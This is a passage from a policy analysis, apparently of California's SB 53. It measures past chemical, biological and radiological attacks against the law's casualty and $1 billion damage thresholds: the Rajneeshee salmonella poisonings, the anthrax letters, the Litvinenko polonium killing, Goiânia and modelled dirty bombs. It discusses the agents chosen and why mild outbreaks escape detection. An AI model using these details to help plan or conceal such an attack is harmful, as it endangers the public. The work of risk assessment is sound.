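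James Weaver, an Oregon congressman, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. In *The town that was poisoned* (1985), a speech to the House of Representatives, he argued that the employees were victims too, since they ate where they worked. Guests at one restaurant's private banquets had stayed well, although the same staff prepared their food. Weaver conceded that there was no direct evidence of sabotage, but concluded that someone had poisoned the town, and then described the commune's quarrel with the county.

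Weaver was right about the crime, but at least one of his figures was weaker than it sounded. He told the House that The Dalles had had no reported cases of salmonella since 1978, but Török and colleagues found 16 positive samples in the local health department's reports for 1980 to 1983. Both could be right, because the department also covered neighbouring Sherman County. Either way, 715 cases in a few weeks was extraordinary for a place that size.

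Investigators found proof only when the commune fell apart. Sheela and other leaders fled to Europe in September 1985, and Rajneesh publicly accused them of crimes. On 2 October, investigators searched the commune's laboratory and found salmonella that the CDC matched to the outbreak, according to Food Safety News, a trade news site. In July 1986, Sheela and Ma Anand Puja, who ran the commune's medical corporation, pleaded guilty to their parts in the poisonings. Puja was sentenced to four and a half years for the poisonings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Aide to Indian Guru Pleads Guilty to Charges*.

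*Ma Sheela Gets 4 1/2 Years for Fraud, Wiretapping* reported that the formal charge was conspiracy to tamper with consumer products, so a search of court records for biological attacks could easily miss the case.

### How many people were seriously hurt

The CDC's letter reported 715 cases. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a journal article, gives the later total of 751, now the usual figure, and says all of these patients had "severe gastrointestinal poisoning". If taken literally, that description would put the attack about 700 people over the threshold.

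The criteria for counting cases do not support the word "severe". Of the 715 people in the letter, 342 tested positive for salmonella. The other 373 qualified by having diarrhoea and at least three other symptoms from a list that included headache and nausea. Weaver told the House that another 117 people had "severe symptoms", but the CDC described them only as people with a stomach illness that did not meet its definition of a case. A positive test was enough to be counted, so some of the official cases may not have been ill. Of the restaurant employees who tested positive, 26 denied having had any symptoms.

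Hospital admissions are a better guide to serious injury. If every admission counts, the total is 45, which falls below the fifty-person threshold. But the CDC wrote "at least 45", and its count was probably incomplete. Investigators relied mostly on ill people phoning in, and Török and colleagues note that travellers on the interstate highway often stop in The Dalles. Someone who ate there and was admitted to hospital in another state might never have been counted.

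About one known case in 16 led to a hospital admission. At that rate, about 95 missed cases would have included the six further admissions needed to exceed fifty. The true rate among missed cases was probably lower, because officials were more likely to hear about a hospital patient than about someone who stayed at home. Some of the 45 patients admitted may also have been in hospital only for observation, which California's workplace definition excludes. The attack most likely falls just short of the threshold when judged by admissions.

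Fewer victims would qualify under the Penal Code's stricter battery definition. A pregnant woman of 34 and her baby, who was born in septic shock, both barely survived and would clearly qualify. Most people who recover from a few days of food poisoning would not, unless they lost consciousness. Weaver listed fainting among the effects of salmonella, but the CDC's letter does not record how many patients fainted. About one in 15 of the 751 would have had to faint, or suffer something comparable, for the attack to meet the fifty-person threshold.

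| What counts towards the total | People | Result at a threshold of more than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0 | fails |
| Deaths and serious physical impairment | 2 documented; no full count | probably fails |
| Deaths and hospital admissions | at least 45 | fails on the recorded figure |
| Deaths and all recorded cases | 751 | passes |

### Two waves and ten restaurants

At least 88 people fell ill in the first wave, which began around 9 September, and at least 586 in the second, which began about ten days later. It seems natural to call the two waves one incident, because the same group caused both, in the same town and for the same purpose. The bacteria from every restaurant also had the same genetic profile, which suggests a single source.

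Counting the two waves and ten restaurants together or separately doesn't change whether the poisonings pass the threshold of 50. Together they account for 45 recorded hospital admissions, and counting them separately would only give smaller numbers. If ordinary food poisoning counted as serious injury, each wave would pass the threshold by itself. At least one restaurant would too, because the CDC traced 274 customers' cases to four restaurants, an average of more than 68 each.

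On 29 August, before the outbreak, county judge William Hulse and another commissioner fell ill after drinking water that commune members gave them at Rajneeshpuram. Hulse spent two days in hospital. Sheela later pleaded guilty to giving two county officials poisoned water. Even if this is counted as part of the same campaign as the restaurant poisonings, the number of hospital admissions rises only to 46.

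### Lost business and the dollar test

The outbreak "drained the town's economy", according to the Taipei Times (2001). A restaurant's lost business may not count as a loss of property under SB 53, but the losses were too small to reach the law's $1 billion threshold either way. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold is about $315 million in 1984 dollars, or about $30,000 for every resident of The Dalles, roughly twice the average American's yearly income at the time. The food that ten restaurants threw away was clearly property, but it would have cost very little by comparison.

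Sheela's plea bargain included a payment of $469,000. According to the Los Angeles Times, it covered fines and restitution for a fire that she had set at the county planning office, not compensation to the restaurants.

Lost business could matter more in an attack on a food sold nationwide. Bernett's master's thesis, *U.S. Biodefense & Homeland Security* (2006), reports that an E. coli outbreak from contaminated spinach was costing American growers $50 million to $100 million a month. At that rate, losses would reach $1 billion in 10 to 20 months. Much of that would presumably be lost sales rather than destroyed crops, and might not count.

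### A year with no attack to count

By January 1985, the CDC had found 715 of the eventual 751 cases, but officials did not yet know that the outbreak was an attack. The official finding was that restaurant staff had probably spread a common infection. SB 53 counts harm from an incident involving a weapon, so even if the law had existed and 60 people had died, nobody could have applied it to The Dalles for about a year.

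Residents were quicker to suspect a plot. Many feared in the months after the outbreak that the commune would poison the town's water next, according to HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town*, and commune members did not begin talking to federal investigators for more than a year. The first official account of the attack was the 1997 paper by Török, who had co-signed the CDC's letter, and colleagues. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a survey of cases since 1900, partly blames the long delay in publishing it on a general lack of interest in past attacks.

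Late recognition can also make the casualty figures less precise. Investigators looking for the source of a natural outbreak had little reason to record how severe each patient's illness was or to follow up with patients. Japan's relief payments left at least a partial record of how badly Aum's victims were hurt, but for The Dalles there may never be a more exact figure than "at least 45" hospital admissions.

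Other attackers also have reason to make an outbreak look natural. Carus observes that virtually all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, in many cases because their plans depend on it. Bernett compares the Oregon poisonings with the anthrax letters and concludes that the type or lethality of the agent affects whether officials detect an outbreak and trace it to an attacker. An attack that causes a common, mild infection therefore stays below the threshold both because it seriously injures few people and because officials have little reason to suspect a crime. For the same reason, any historical total for biological terrorism may be missing attacks that are still mistaken for accidental food poisoning.

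### Whether the law is right to leave it out

The attack in The Dalles would probably not meet the threshold, although one group poisoned 751 people there. There is a good case for leaving it out, because the leaders wanted to keep voters at home and chose an agent that would incapacitate people rather than one likely to kill them. In *Food Safety* (1999), the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported that this attack and one other deliberate contamination caused "short-term illnesses" but no deaths.

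Public health services also deal with this kind of harm all the time. Weaver himself cited about 40,000 reported salmonella cases a year in the United States, and a then-recent outbreak of 1,200 cases from pork at a festival in Georgia. In The Dalles, new cases fell abruptly after health officials asked restaurants to close their salad bars. It would be odd for a law on catastrophic risk to cover an outbreak that a county health department, with some federal help, brought under control within weeks.

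Oxford University Press describes the poisonings as arguably less a form of bioterrorism than a simple criminal attempt to manipulate an election. This distinction has little bearing on SB 53, which does not require an attacker to be a terrorist. It is also a weak reason to leave the case out of a history of bioterrorism, since Carus's definition covers any group that uses a biological agent for a political or religious cause, whether or not it wants to frighten anyone.

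The attackers' choice of agent is also a weaker excuse than it seems. As Weaver pointed out, they could not have known how many people they would poison or whether anyone would die, and two people nearly died.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, which weakens the better argument for exclusion, that the harm was in fact limited. The leaders meant the September poisonings as a rehearsal, so the 45 hospital admissions give very little indication of the danger from people who had just found out that their method worked.

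## The 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters infected about half as many people as were hospitalized after the Oregon poisonings, and five of those infected died. These casualties are well below the fifty-person threshold. But cleaning the contaminated buildings took more than three years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so whether the attack would qualify depends on the dollar threshold.

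### The mailings and the investigation

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes containing anthrax spores, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two, postmarked 18 September, went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. Another probably reached American Media, a publisher in Florida, although investigators never found that envelope. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy in Washington.

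People began to fall ill within days of the first mailing, but nobody recognised an attack until early October, when doctors diagnosed anthrax in Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media. He died on 5 October. Two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died over the next seven weeks. The last two had no known contact with the letters and may have caught the disease from other mail that the letters had contaminated.

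In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court heard the evidence. Much of it was genetic. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept, then ruled out the other people who had access to it.

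The FBI had asked the National Research Council to check its scientific methods. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the link between the flask and the letters was "not as conclusive as stated" by the department. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The council reviewed only the science and took no position on anyone's guilt.

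The sender's identity matters for deciding whether the two mailings were one incident. It also matters for any argument about AI, because if Ivins was the sender, he was an expert who would have needed little help. It doesn't affect the casualty count or the cost of the cleanup.

### Twenty-two infections

*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports the CDC's count of 22 cases. Eleven were inhalational anthrax, which starts in the lungs, and all five people who died had this form. The other 11 were the milder skin form, and four of these were only suspected cases. In March 2002, a worker in a laboratory testing samples for the investigation also developed skin anthrax, which brings the total to 23.

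The attack falls below the threshold however serious injury is defined. Some of the skin cases might not meet a strict definition, but even counting all 23 people leaves the total 28 short of the required 51. The CDC acknowledged that doctors may have mistaken some skin cases for infected spider bites and treated them without testing for anthrax. The attack would reach the threshold only if doctors had missed at least 28 serious cases in this way.

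In addition to the 22 cases, the Department of Justice's summary reports that 31 people tested positive for exposure to the spores. A positive test of this kind shows only that spores reached a person, so these 31 do not count toward the fifty-person threshold, even though adding them would bring the total to 53. At the Senate office building where Daschle's staff opened the letter addressed to him, 28 of 625 people had positive nasal swabs. Jernigan and colleagues report no further cases among people who started antibiotics at the sites where investigators suspected exposure.

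The total could reach 51 only if it included people who never had anthrax. About 32,000 people started preventive antibiotics, and officials advised some 10,300 of them to take a full 60-day course. If one in 1,100 of the 32,000 had a severe reaction to the drugs, they would supply the 28 people needed to reach 51. American courts often hold a wrongdoer responsible for harm from medical treatment that the wrong made necessary, which gives this argument some support, but it would need evidence of that many severe reactions. Lasting trauma among postal workers might also count if the law covers psychological injury.

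Jernigan and colleagues concluded that antibiotics "almost certainly averted disease in senate staff" and probably prevented further cases among postal workers. A developer assessing risk under SB 53 should therefore not treat 23 cases as the most such an attack could cause.

### What the letters cost

Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia of Concordia University in Montreal estimated that the clean-up cost about $320 million. According to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*, they drew on GAO information and other material, and their estimate covers testing in 26 structures, cleaning in seven (including two mail centres), and further cleaning at six businesses. The magazine may have combined two lists, because the Department of Justice gives the same numbers, 26 buildings tested and seven contaminated, for Capitol Hill alone.

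Later scientific papers use the estimate slightly differently. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide in the Decontamination* gives $320 million as the cost of environmental remediation across the country. *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy* cites Schmitt and Zacchia for a figure of more than $290 million for decontamination alone. The difference is presumably the cost of testing and similar work.

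Figures for individual buildings suggest that the estimate is about right. ASIS International's *Lessons from the Anthrax Attacks* (2005) puts the cost of cleaning postal buildings at more than $200 million. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports that $130 million of this went on the Brentwood mail centre in Washington. It also reports that the Environmental Protection Agency spent $41.7 million on government buildings in the city. The Department of Justice gives only $27 million for the agency's work, but that covers Capitol Hill alone. The postal total and the agency's $41.7 million add up to about $240 million, which leaves $50 million to $80 million of the estimate for businesses and everything else.

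Part of the cost reflects inexperience and caution. Nobody had needed to rid whole public buildings of a biological weapon before, and no product was federally registered for use against anthrax spores. GAO's *Anthrax Detection* (2005) called on agencies to validate their sampling to increase confidence in negative results. A building is likely to stay closed longer if nobody trusts its negative tests. The National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005) found that social, economic and political circumstances affected how people defined the health risk, and so presumably how much cleaning they demanded. The same spores could therefore cause more or less "damage" depending on how cautious the building's owners were.

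The FBI's figure is more than three times as high. Four years after the attacks, Lengel's *FBI probe of 2001 anthrax attacks yields no arrests; trail going cold* reported that an FBI document put the damage at more than $1 billion, "including cleanup costs", but gave no breakdown. By 2011, Government Executive was describing $1 billion as the FBI's estimate of the cost "to clean up the mess". The earlier figure covered more than cleanup, and the building-by-building figures don't support a cleanup cost of $1 billion.

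Medical costs explain only part of the gap. Zacchia and Schmitt (2018), in *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks*, estimated them at about $177 million. They used research papers and news reports to work out how many people were exposed, took antibiotics or became ill, then applied recorded costs where available and modelled costs elsewhere. The largest share was for people who sought preventive treatment with no sign that they had been near a letter. Cleaning and medical costs together come to about $497 million, roughly half the FBI's figure.

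The Postal Service expected much larger losses. Gottron (2002), in *The U.S. Postal Service Response to the Threat of Bioterrorism*, a report for Congress, gives its projections from a few months after the attacks:

- $60 million to treat workers and to test and clean buildings
- $1.2 billion in the 2002 financial year to protect postal workers and start evaluating ways to protect people who receive mail
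- $2 billion in lost revenue that year, because people were sending less mail

The first of these three forecasts was much too low, since cleaning Brentwood alone cost more than twice as much. The Postal Service was asking Congress for money at the time, so it had a reason not to underestimate the other two.

### Which costs are damage to property

The $320 million clean-up should count as "damage to, or loss of, property", since cleaning is a form of repair. The contents of the buildings add little to that figure. The Postal Service quarantined more than 1.8 million letters and other items at its two worst-affected centres, but even if all of them had been destroyed, at $20 each the loss would have been about $36 million.

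The owners also lost the use of their buildings. Brentwood stayed closed for 26 months and the Trenton mail centre in New Jersey for almost 41. None of the published totals includes the value of this lost use. At the prices of the time, cleaning falls $680 million short of the threshold, so use of the two centres would have had to be worth about $10 million a month each to make up the difference. At that rate, 13 months' use of Brentwood would have been worth as much as the whole job of decontaminating it, which is hard to believe of a mail-sorting building. The Senate office building was closed for only about three months, too short a time to change this conclusion.

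Medical care and preventive antibiotics were response costs, not property damage, and including them would still leave the total at about half the threshold.

The Postal Service's lost revenue is the largest cost that the attack itself caused, and it would pass the dollar test on its own. Although a lawyer could argue that income is "intangible property", the Postal Service had no right to money from customers who had not yet bought a stamp, so it is hard to say that it lost something it owned. The July 2025 draft covered rights in money, but that wording would not have removed this objection. Much of the fall in mail was also due to fear and would have happened even if the Postal Service had cleaned every building overnight.

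Most of the $1.2 billion for protection was for new equipment. The main items in Gottron's table add up to $1,002 million, just over the threshold, and include air filters, masks, detectors and machines to sterilise mail. This equipment reduced the danger from future attacks but didn't repair any damage from the letters. Congress gave the Postal Service $500 million towards its costs, but that also covered repairs after the attacks of 11 September, so it isn't a measure of anthrax damage either.

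Later spending on biodefence was far larger, but it fits the statutory phrase even less well, because Congress chose to spend the money to prevent future attacks and the letters were only one of its reasons. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 provided $5.6 billion over ten years for new vaccines and drugs, according to Government Executive. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2006 that the government had set aside about $18 billion for biodefence research in five years, and St. Louis Public Radio put all American biosecurity spending since 2001 at about $67 billion.

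| What counts as property damage | Prices of the day | Approximate value today | Dollar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning only | $320 million | $580 million | fails |
| Cleaning and medical costs | $497 million | $900 million | fails |
| Cleaning and new postal protection | $1.52 billion | $2.7 billion | passes |
| Cleaning and lost postal revenue | $2.32 billion | $4.2 billion | passes |
| Everything in the FBI's figure | more than $1 billion | more than $1.8 billion | passes |

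On the most natural reading of SB 53, the attack does not meet the dollar threshold. To argue that it does, one has to count lost business or preventive spending as property damage, or rely on an FBI total whose components are unknown.

### Inflation and a fixed threshold

The table treats all the figures as being in 2001 prices, which is only roughly right. The Postal Service's projections and the sums spent on particular buildings are in dollars of the time. The $320 million is probably the total of bills that agencies and companies paid over several years, but it may include some adjustment for inflation, since Schmitt and Zacchia published it in 2012. If it is in roughly 2012 prices, it is worth around $470 million today instead of $580 million. It is also unclear which year's prices the medical estimate and the FBI's figure are in. None of this changes the result for cleaning alone.

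Inflation has nevertheless brought the attack closer to the threshold. At today's prices, it would pass if it had caused about $230 million (in 2001 money) of other property losses on top of the clean-up. To reach that figure, the two mail centres would have to be worth about $3.4 million a month each, which still seems too high, but no longer absurdly so.

The choice between past and current prices also affects how much of the FBI's figure has to be property damage. Nearly all of a total just above $1 billion would have to count as property damage at the prices of the time, but a little over half would be enough at today's prices. Known cleaning costs make up about a third of the total, so the missing breakdown could determine whether the attack meets the damage threshold.

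If prices rise at a rate *i* each year, the real value of the threshold after *t* years is

$1 billion ÷ (1 + *i*)^*t*.

If inflation runs at 2.5 per cent a year, the real value of SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold will halve in about 28 years. A clean-up that costs $580 million now would cost $1 billion in about 22 years, so a repeat of the anthrax letters would reach the threshold on clean-up costs alone by about 2048, without any change to the law. Inflation does not affect the casualty threshold, which stays at more than 50 people. Over time, SB 53 will therefore cover more attacks that contaminate property, but no more that hurt people.

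A repeat attack might also cost less in real terms, because agencies learned a lot from the first clean-up. That could delay the date by some years. It would be simpler to raise the dollar figure with inflation, as SB 1047 would have done.

### Two mailings and a shared building

The Department of Justice describes the attacks as occurring "on two separate occasions", and the two mailings had different targets and wording. But all four recovered letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and a Trenton postmark, and they contained the same strain of anthrax. If Ivins sent them all, as the department concluded, they look like one person's campaign. Whether they were also one coordinated operation depends on whether he planned the second mailing from the start, and he has since died, so he can't be asked.

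Jernigan and colleagues linked 11 cases to the September letters and eight to the October letters, and could not assign the other three. The total of 22 is far below 51, so the number of casualties falls short of the threshold whether the two mailings are counted together or separately.

The costs are harder to divide between the two mailings. The October mailing contaminated Brentwood and the Senate offices, but *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) reports that letters from both mailings passed through the Trenton centre. Nobody can say how much of the centre's cleaning bill each mailing caused. The date when someone fell ill doesn't always show which mailing infected them. Two people at the New York Post developed skin anthrax in late October, after the senators' letters had arrived, but they caught it by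 handling the newspaper's September letter when someone moved it.

If only cleaning costs count, treating the mailings separately doesn't change the result, because even the combined total is too small. It could change the result under the FBI's figure. If that figure were only slightly above $1 billion and consisted entirely of property damage, the attack would meet the threshold as one incident, but each mailing might fall short on its own. Lost postal revenue would be even harder to divide between the mailings, since people who were afraid to open their mail in November 2001 were reacting to both.

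### High costs with few casualties

The clean-up cost about $14.5 million for each of the 22 people in the CDC's main count. The Tokyo attack injured thousands of people but required comparatively little cleaning. Anthrax spores can survive for years, so a building may remain dangerous long after the last patient has recovered or died, and some radioactive materials create the same problem.

The National Academies wrote that the letters "did not cause catastrophic morbidity or mortality" but had "enormous economic and social consequences". The attack reached 43 per cent of the casualty threshold, if every infected person in the main count was seriously hurt, and about 58 per cent of the dollar threshold at today's prices. Together these shares come to just over 100 per cent, but SB 53 does not combine the two kinds of harm.

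## Radiological attacks and poisonings

Radioactive material, like anthrax spores, can keep a building closed long after an attack. No radiological attack on record appears to have come close to either of SB 53's thresholds, but officials have estimated that an attack in a city would cause more than $20 billion in damage.

A radiological attack exposes people or places to material that is already radioactive. It does not involve the runaway reaction of a nuclear weapon, which splits or fuses atoms and can destroy a city with blast and heat. A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so its blast is no larger than that of a conventional bomb of the same size. SB 53 names both radiological and nuclear weapons, but only a nuclear explosion in a populated area would be almost certain to pass the casualty test.

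### A thin record

One database of events involving non-state actors lists 57 radiological events from 1990 to 2020, including plots and threats. Together they caused no deaths and 50 injuries. Even if all 57 had been a single incident and every injury had been serious, the total would be one short of the 51 that the casualty test requires.

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) is the University of Maryland's record of terrorist attacks by non-state actors since 1970. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) reports 12 radiation attacks in the database up to 2018, with no deaths or injuries. Ten of the 12 involved monazite, a weakly radioactive mineral.

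In one frequently cited case, in November 1995, the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television station where to find a container of caesium-137 in a Moscow park. Nobody had dispersed the contents, and nobody was hurt. The episode shows that an armed group considered a radiological attack, but not how much harm one would do.

In 2002, a nuclear scientist in Guangzhou, China, used a radioactive source against a business rival who worked at a hospital. *Guangzhou radiological assault, 2002* (Johnston, 2007), an entry in a private database that cites press reports, lists 75 people injured: the rival, 13 colleagues with moderate symptoms and 61 with minor ones. If the rival and all the moderate cases were serious, there were 14 serious injuries. A pregnant colleague nearly miscarried, which could make it 15 if her case was listed as minor. The attack passes the fifty-person threshold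 only if minor injuries count. It is also not in the list of 57 events, which excludes crimes with no ideological motive.

### The killing of Alexander Litvinenko

Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) who had become a British citizen, died in London on 23 November 2006, three weeks after swallowing polonium-210, a radioactive substance. His doctors learned the cause of his illness only hours before he died. In the Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016), the chairman of the public inquiry, Sir Robert Owen, wrote that he was sure Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun had poisoned Litvinenko. He considered it a "strong probability" that Lugovoy acted under the FSB's direction, and found that President Vladimir Putin had probably approved the operation.

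The killing fits SB 53's wording on weapons, because polonium used to kill is a radiological weapon in any ordinary sense. The law does not distinguish between terrorists, criminals and agents of a state, and its exclusion for government activity covers only lawful activity of the American federal government. But an assassin usually wants to kill one person, and the casualty test requires 51, so a state could carry out dozens of such killings over the years without any of them reaching the threshold.

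Grouping these attacks together would not meet the threshold. Owen was sure that the two men had also tried to poison Litvinenko on 16 October, but the victim was the same. Witnesses told the inquiry that two other men who died in Russia in 2004 might have been victims of radioactive poison, though the evidence was circumstantial. If all three deaths were counted as one campaign, the total would still be 48 short.

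The polonium also reached bystanders. Police examined more than 60 places, including aeroplanes and a football stadium. Eleven locations in London had enough contamination to pose a health risk, according to *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* (2011).

*Collateral contamination concomitant to the polonium-210 poisoning of Mr Alexander Litvinenko*, by Harrison, Smith and colleagues, describes urine tests on more than 800 people. Most had no more polonium than an ordinary diet can explain. The researchers give the others' doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects the likely harm to health. People typically receive 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

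- 86 people received less than 1 mSv
- 43 people received 1 to 10 mSv
- eight people, mostly staff of one hotel, received more than 10 and up to 100 mSv

Russian doctors treated two more people, who had much higher radiation doses. Harrison and colleagues estimated the doses at about 5,000 and 800 mSv, assuming each person swallowed half of the polonium and breathed in the rest.

If both were seriously injured, the combined count is three. Adding the eight people in the highest-dose British group brings it to 11. The total passes 50 only if it also includes the 43 people who received 1 to 10 mSv, which brings it to 54, but doses that small cause no immediate illness.

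The clean-up in London is also unlikely to have met the dollar test. To meet it, damage at the 11 locations would have had to average about $91 million each, but the contamination affected only parts of the hotels, restaurants and offices involved.

### The Goiânia accident

A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives a better idea of what scattered radioactive material can do. Two people scavenging for scrap unknowingly broke open a medical radiation source containing caesium-137, and relatives and neighbours handled the contents over the following days. The accident could not meet SB 53's definition because nobody used a weapon, but one can still compare the harm with the law's thresholds.

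The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), reports that 20 people needed hospital treatment and four of them died, so the combined count by hospital admissions is 20. It also reports that 28 people had radiation burns. The two groups probably overlap, and together they include between 28 and 48 people. Even the upper figure is three short of the threshold, and some burns may have been too mild to count.

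Officials checked about 112,000 people, roughly one in nine of the city's residents, and found 249 with radioactive material on or in their bodies. Counting all 249 would put the accident far above the threshold, but people who were contaminated were not necessarily injured. Some had very high levels after eating with contaminated hands, while others may have needed little more than washing.

A single medical source caused extensive property damage. The IAEA reports significant contamination in 85 houses. The authorities evacuated 200 people from 41 of them and demolished seven houses. The clean-up lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. According to *Goiania's Legacy*, an article from the International Radiation Protection Association, the waste must stay isolated for 300 years.

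The accident still almost certainly fails the dollar test. If the only damage was to those 85 houses, which were in one of the poorer parts of the city, it would have had to average nearly $12 million per house to pass.

Strict rules also raised the cost of the clean-up. The IAEA found that officials, under political and social pressure, had set their first limits for evacuation and access at about one tenth of the lowest internationally recommended levels. It attributed the large volume of waste directly to these strict standards. As with the anthrax letters, the cost depended partly on how much contamination people would accept.

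### What a dirty bomb could cost

Contamination in the business district of a rich city would cost far more. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) gives the results of two studies in which Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, modelled dirty bombs of different sizes.

| | Larger device | Considerably smaller device |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
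| Deaths from the evacuation | 1,500 | 800 |
| Damage | about $30 billion | $24 billion |
| Share that must be property damage to pass the dollar test | just over 3 per cent | just over 4 per cent |

These totals include relocation and cleanup costs, and probably lost business, so not all of the money would count as property damage under SB 53. The result for the anthrax letters depended on which costs counted, but that hardly matters here because such a small share has to qualify. In a Sandia National Laboratories scenario for Lower Manhattan, officials evacuate 195,000 people, so property damage of about $5,100 per evacuee would reach $1 billion.

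If the evacuation deaths count, they would also pass the casualty test. They are less certain than the property damage, because a slower or smaller evacuation might prevent many of them. A court would also have to accept that the attack caused these deaths even though officials ordered the evacuation. In the Manhattan scenario, the only direct deaths and serious injuries come from the blast, and there might be fewer than 51 of them.

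Contamination can also be expensive without a mass evacuation. An accidental leak at a Seattle medical centre in 2019 involved only a small amount of radioactive material, but GAO puts the clean-up and other costs at $150 million for one building. ASIS International gives $156 million and says the leak affected more than 80 research programmes. At either figure, damage to seven such buildings would exceed $1 billion if all of it counted as property loss. An attack could therefore pass the $1 billion test while seriously injuring very few people.

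The large estimates come from models, and the Manhattan scenario assumes that officials follow federal guidance on when residents should move away. That guidance isn't binding, and a looser standard would mean fewer evacuees and lower costs. But if all the damage was to property, the smaller device would fail the dollar test only if the true figure was at least about 96 per cent below the $24 billion estimate.

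The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the security of radioactive material in the United States, replied that GAO's evidence was not enough to justify changing its rules. It judges the risk by early deaths and direct radiation injuries. Euronews (2019) quotes David Trimble of GAO as saying the NRC's approach assumed that a dirty bomb "would not be a high consequence event". The technology site Gizmodo reports that GAO later found the NRC had still not included economic consequences in its regulations. The disagreement resembles the difference between SB 53's two tests, since a dirty bomb might be minor by the NRC's criteria but catastrophic if the cost of contamination is counted.

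### Cancers that appear years later

Radiation can also cause cancer, usually years or decades after exposure. Unlike the victims of Aum's attacks who died long afterwards, someone who develops cancer 20 years after a dirty bomb may have felt well at the time, so a count made soon after the attack would miss them.

One can estimate the number of such deaths without knowing who the victims will be. If *N* people receive an average dose of *d* sieverts (1 sievert is 1,000 mSv), and each sievert adds *r* to a person's chance of dying of cancer, then

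expected extra cancer deaths = *N* × *d* × *r*.

A common value for *r* is about 0.05, or 5 per cent per sievert. If 100,000 people each received 20 mSv (0.02 Sv), the estimate would be 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100 deaths, about twice the casualty threshold. But about 20,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and doctors could not tell which deaths the attack had caused. Scientists also disagree about whether risk stays proportional to dose at such low doses, so the true number could be much smaller.

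Delayed cancers would add little to the death toll in the Litvinenko case. Even if each of the 137 people with raised readings in Britain received the highest dose in their group, the formula gives fewer than 0.1 extra deaths. Harrison and colleagues infer a "notably increased risk of cancer" for only one person, one of the two whom Russian doctors treated.

Radiation-induced cancers could change the result for Goiânia. It would take between three and 23 cases among people not already counted to bring the total to 51, depending on how many of the burned patients were also in hospital. Dozens of the 249 contaminated people would probably develop cancer in their lifetimes even without the accident, so it could be impossible to prove that the accident had crossed the threshold.

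A developer assessing risk in advance could include expected cancers as foreseeable harm without identifying any patients. But after a real attack, officials would have to choose between an early count that is probably too low and an estimate that nobody can check against individual cases.

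## How many attacks on record pass fifty

Of the attacks examined so far, only Aum Shinrikyo's pass the casualty test, and Matsumoto passes only if hospital admission counts as a serious injury. Neither attack passes on deaths alone. But the attacks examined so far are famous ones, so we can infer little from them about how often a CBR attack seriously hurts more than 50 people. Measuring that would require a list of every known attack with the number of dead and seriously injured in each, and nobody has compiled one. The closest substitutes are two databases at the University of Maryland, which count deaths and injuries but do not separate serious injuries from mild ones.

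### Two databases and what they leave out

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the university, runs both databases. The older one, the GTD, contains more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). Staff compile it from media reports and exclude acts by governments. START warns that the GTD does not include every insurgent attack, because a rebel attack on soldiers may be an act of war rather than terrorism.

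The second database covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events and begins in 1990. START built it because most earlier lists were either very narrow or included events that nobody had properly checked. It includes only intentional events that involve violence or the threat of it and are the work of people whom no state directly controls. Unlike the GTD, it includes plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025) counts 593 events up to 2024, but only 284 of them were attacks or attempted attacks.

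The CBRN database excludes poisonings with a purely criminal motive, such as revenge or profit. The GTD's rules on motive also exclude most of these poisonings, but SB 53 covers them. START has begun a separate database for them, with 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023.

Both databases depend on public sources, so they capture a larger share of attacks in countries with open courts and a free press. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of the events in the CBRN database. China has 24 events in 35 years, 22 of them from 1998, when the government reported a series of attacks by one group.

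### Totals that disagree

Tin and colleagues found 390 chemical, biological and radiological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2018, less than 0.3 per cent of all terrorist attacks. These 390 attacks killed 930 people and injured 14,167. Chemical attacks caused 921 of the deaths.

The 31 biological attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Oregon's 751 cases must make up nearly all of those injuries, and the anthrax letters caused five of the deaths. If the GTD uses the usual figures for both cases, the other biological attacks together killed or injured 42 people, so none of them could pass the casualty test, even if every injury was serious.

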